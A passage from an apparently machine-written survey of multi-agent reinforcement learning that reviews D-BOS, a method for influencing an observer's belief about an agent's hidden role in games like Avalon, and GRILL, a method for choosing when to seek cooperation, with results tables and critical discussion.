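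For example, suppose an observer believes there is a 50% chance that the ego agent is a spy. The agent takes an action that spies choose 60% of the time and loyal players 30% of the time, so the observer's belief rises to 2/3. If spies also chose this action 30% of the time, the observer would learn nothing from it. The factor $b(1-b)$ is 0.22 at a belief of 2/3 but only about 0.01 at 0.99, so the agent can learn little about how to change the belief of an observer who is almost certain.

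Because all roles share one policy network, the correction could make a spy harder to recognise by making loyal players act like spies. In some versions, Sane and colleagues prevent this by applying the correction only to the part of the policy that belongs to the ego agent's role.

D-BOS has the same structure as LOLA, with the observer's belief in place of its network parameters. A belief over a few roles is much smaller than a network, and D-BOS needs no assumption about how the observer learns. It does assume that the observer interprets actions by applying Bayes' rule with accurate knowledge of how each role plays, but the real observers in the experiments were neural networks that learned alongside the agent.

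Sane and colleagues compared D-BOS with plain PPO and with Bayesian belief manipulation (BBM), an earlier method that always rewards the agent for hiding its role. Besides Avalon, they used a game in which one agent tries to kill a general before others can rescue him, and a coin-collecting game in which one player is secretly either selfish or altruistic. These are the results with standard errors:

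| Method | Avalon, win rate | Rescue game, win rate | Coin game, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| BBM | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| D-BOS, 1 step | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| D-BOS, 3 steps | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| D-BOS, 5 steps | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| D-BOS, 1 step, separate views | 0.557 ± 0.048 | | |
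| D-BOS, 3 steps, separate views | 0.507 ± 0.012 | | |

The rows with separate views use a learned model of what each observer thinks the ego agent can see. The other D-BOS rows use the ego agent's own observation for everyone. Only the versions with separate views clearly beat PPO. In Avalon, all three of their one-step runs won more often than the best PPO run. The best simpler versions lead PPO by about one standard error or less. The results for Avalon and the coin game come from only three training runs per method.

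The best Avalon result came from planning a single belief update ahead, so the table does not support Sane and colleagues' view that the results prove planning several updates ahead is necessary. Modelling each observer separately appears to matter more. Errors also accumulate as the agent looks further ahead. If the agent misjudges each log-likelihood by at most $\varepsilon$, its estimate of an observer's belief after $k$ steps can be off by up to $2k\varepsilon$, summed over the roles. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and five steps, this bound is 1, half the largest possible error of 2. The bound on the error in the gradient grows with $k^2$. Accumulating errors are consistent with the fall in the rescue game from 0.205 at three steps to 0.066 at five, although other causes could produce the same pattern.

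It is also unclear whether the agents learned to reveal and hide their roles as intended. Sane and colleagues argue that a spy in Avalon benefits from deceiving the loyal players while coordinating with the other spy. But win rates don't measure what the players believed, and in one of the two versions of the game the spies know each other from the start, so they have no roles to reveal to each other. BBM's poor results are some evidence against a fixed instruction to deceive, though one of its three Avalon runs did better than every PPO run. All the win rates come from games against opponents that trained alongside the agent, so they may not carry over to unfamiliar opponents.

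### When cooperation is worth attempting

An agent that can win a co-player's cooperation still has to decide whether to seek it. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, study agents whose goals may or may not overlap. One agent may want apples and another oranges, some fruit takes two agents to collect, and nobody knows for certain what the other wants. The goals worth pursuing are those that reward the ego agent and that it can achieve, either alone or with a teammate that also wants them:

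$$\mathcal{G}^{*} = \mathcal{G}^{\text{ego}} \cap \big(\mathcal{G}^{\text{teammate}} \cup \mathcal{G}^{\text{solo}}\big)$$

The experiments use extended versions of two standard tasks. In cooperative reaching, two agents on a grid must meet in the same corner, and each corner is worth 1 or 0 to each agent. An agent that goes to the centre alone gets 0.2. An agent cannot leave a corner or the centre once it gets there, so it should choose a corner worth 1 to it only if the chance that its teammate will join it there is above 20%. The other task is level-based foraging with three kinds of fruit. In both tasks, the ego agent sees a noisy signal of its teammate's goals.

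GRILL learns separately how to pursue a goal and which goal to pursue. It learns to carry out goals by imitating recorded behaviour, because any agent that wants an apple collects it in much the same way. It then uses PPO to learn which goal to choose, a choice that depends on both agents' preferences. A variant, GRILL-M, adds a LIAM-based model of the teammate.

Over 20 training runs per method, both versions of GRILL earned more than PPO, LIAM and another method that models teammates' goals. The lead was clearest in foraging, where GRILL chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time, whether or not the agents' goals overlapped. The other methods often went for fruit that was worth nothing to them or that they could not collect alone. But GRILL was too cautious when cooperation was possible, and passed up joint goals slightly more often than the other methods did.

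In cooperative reaching, every method did much worse when the two agents had no goals in common. Their agents kept going to corners where nobody would join them, and PPO chose the right tile less than 30% of the time. Trying a corner would sometimes be reasonable for an uncertain agent, because the safe option gives so little reward. But the signal here was fairly clear, so most of these attempts were probably mistakes.

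Modelling the teammate helped more when the signal revealed less. In foraging, GRILL-M earned 5.5% more than GRILL when the noise had a variance of 0.05, 95.2% more at a variance of 1, and 142.6% more when there was no signal. At a variance of 0.05, an agent that rounds a single reading to 0 or 1 is wrong about a given goal only about 1% of the time, so modelling the teammate adds little. At a variance of 1, it is wrong 31% of the time, and the teammate's behaviour becomes a much better guide.

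In this task, more information about the other agent made cooperation easier, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it led to defection. The two tasks differ in what the agents had to find out. A forager only needs to know whether its teammate wants the same fruit, because if both want it, neither gains by refusing to help. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player always gains in the current round by defecting, so it needs a reason to expect that cooperating will change what the other does next. The foraging teammates also had fixed goals and no reason to misrepresent them, but a self-interested agent that could benefit from a partner's help might learn to signal a goal it does not have.
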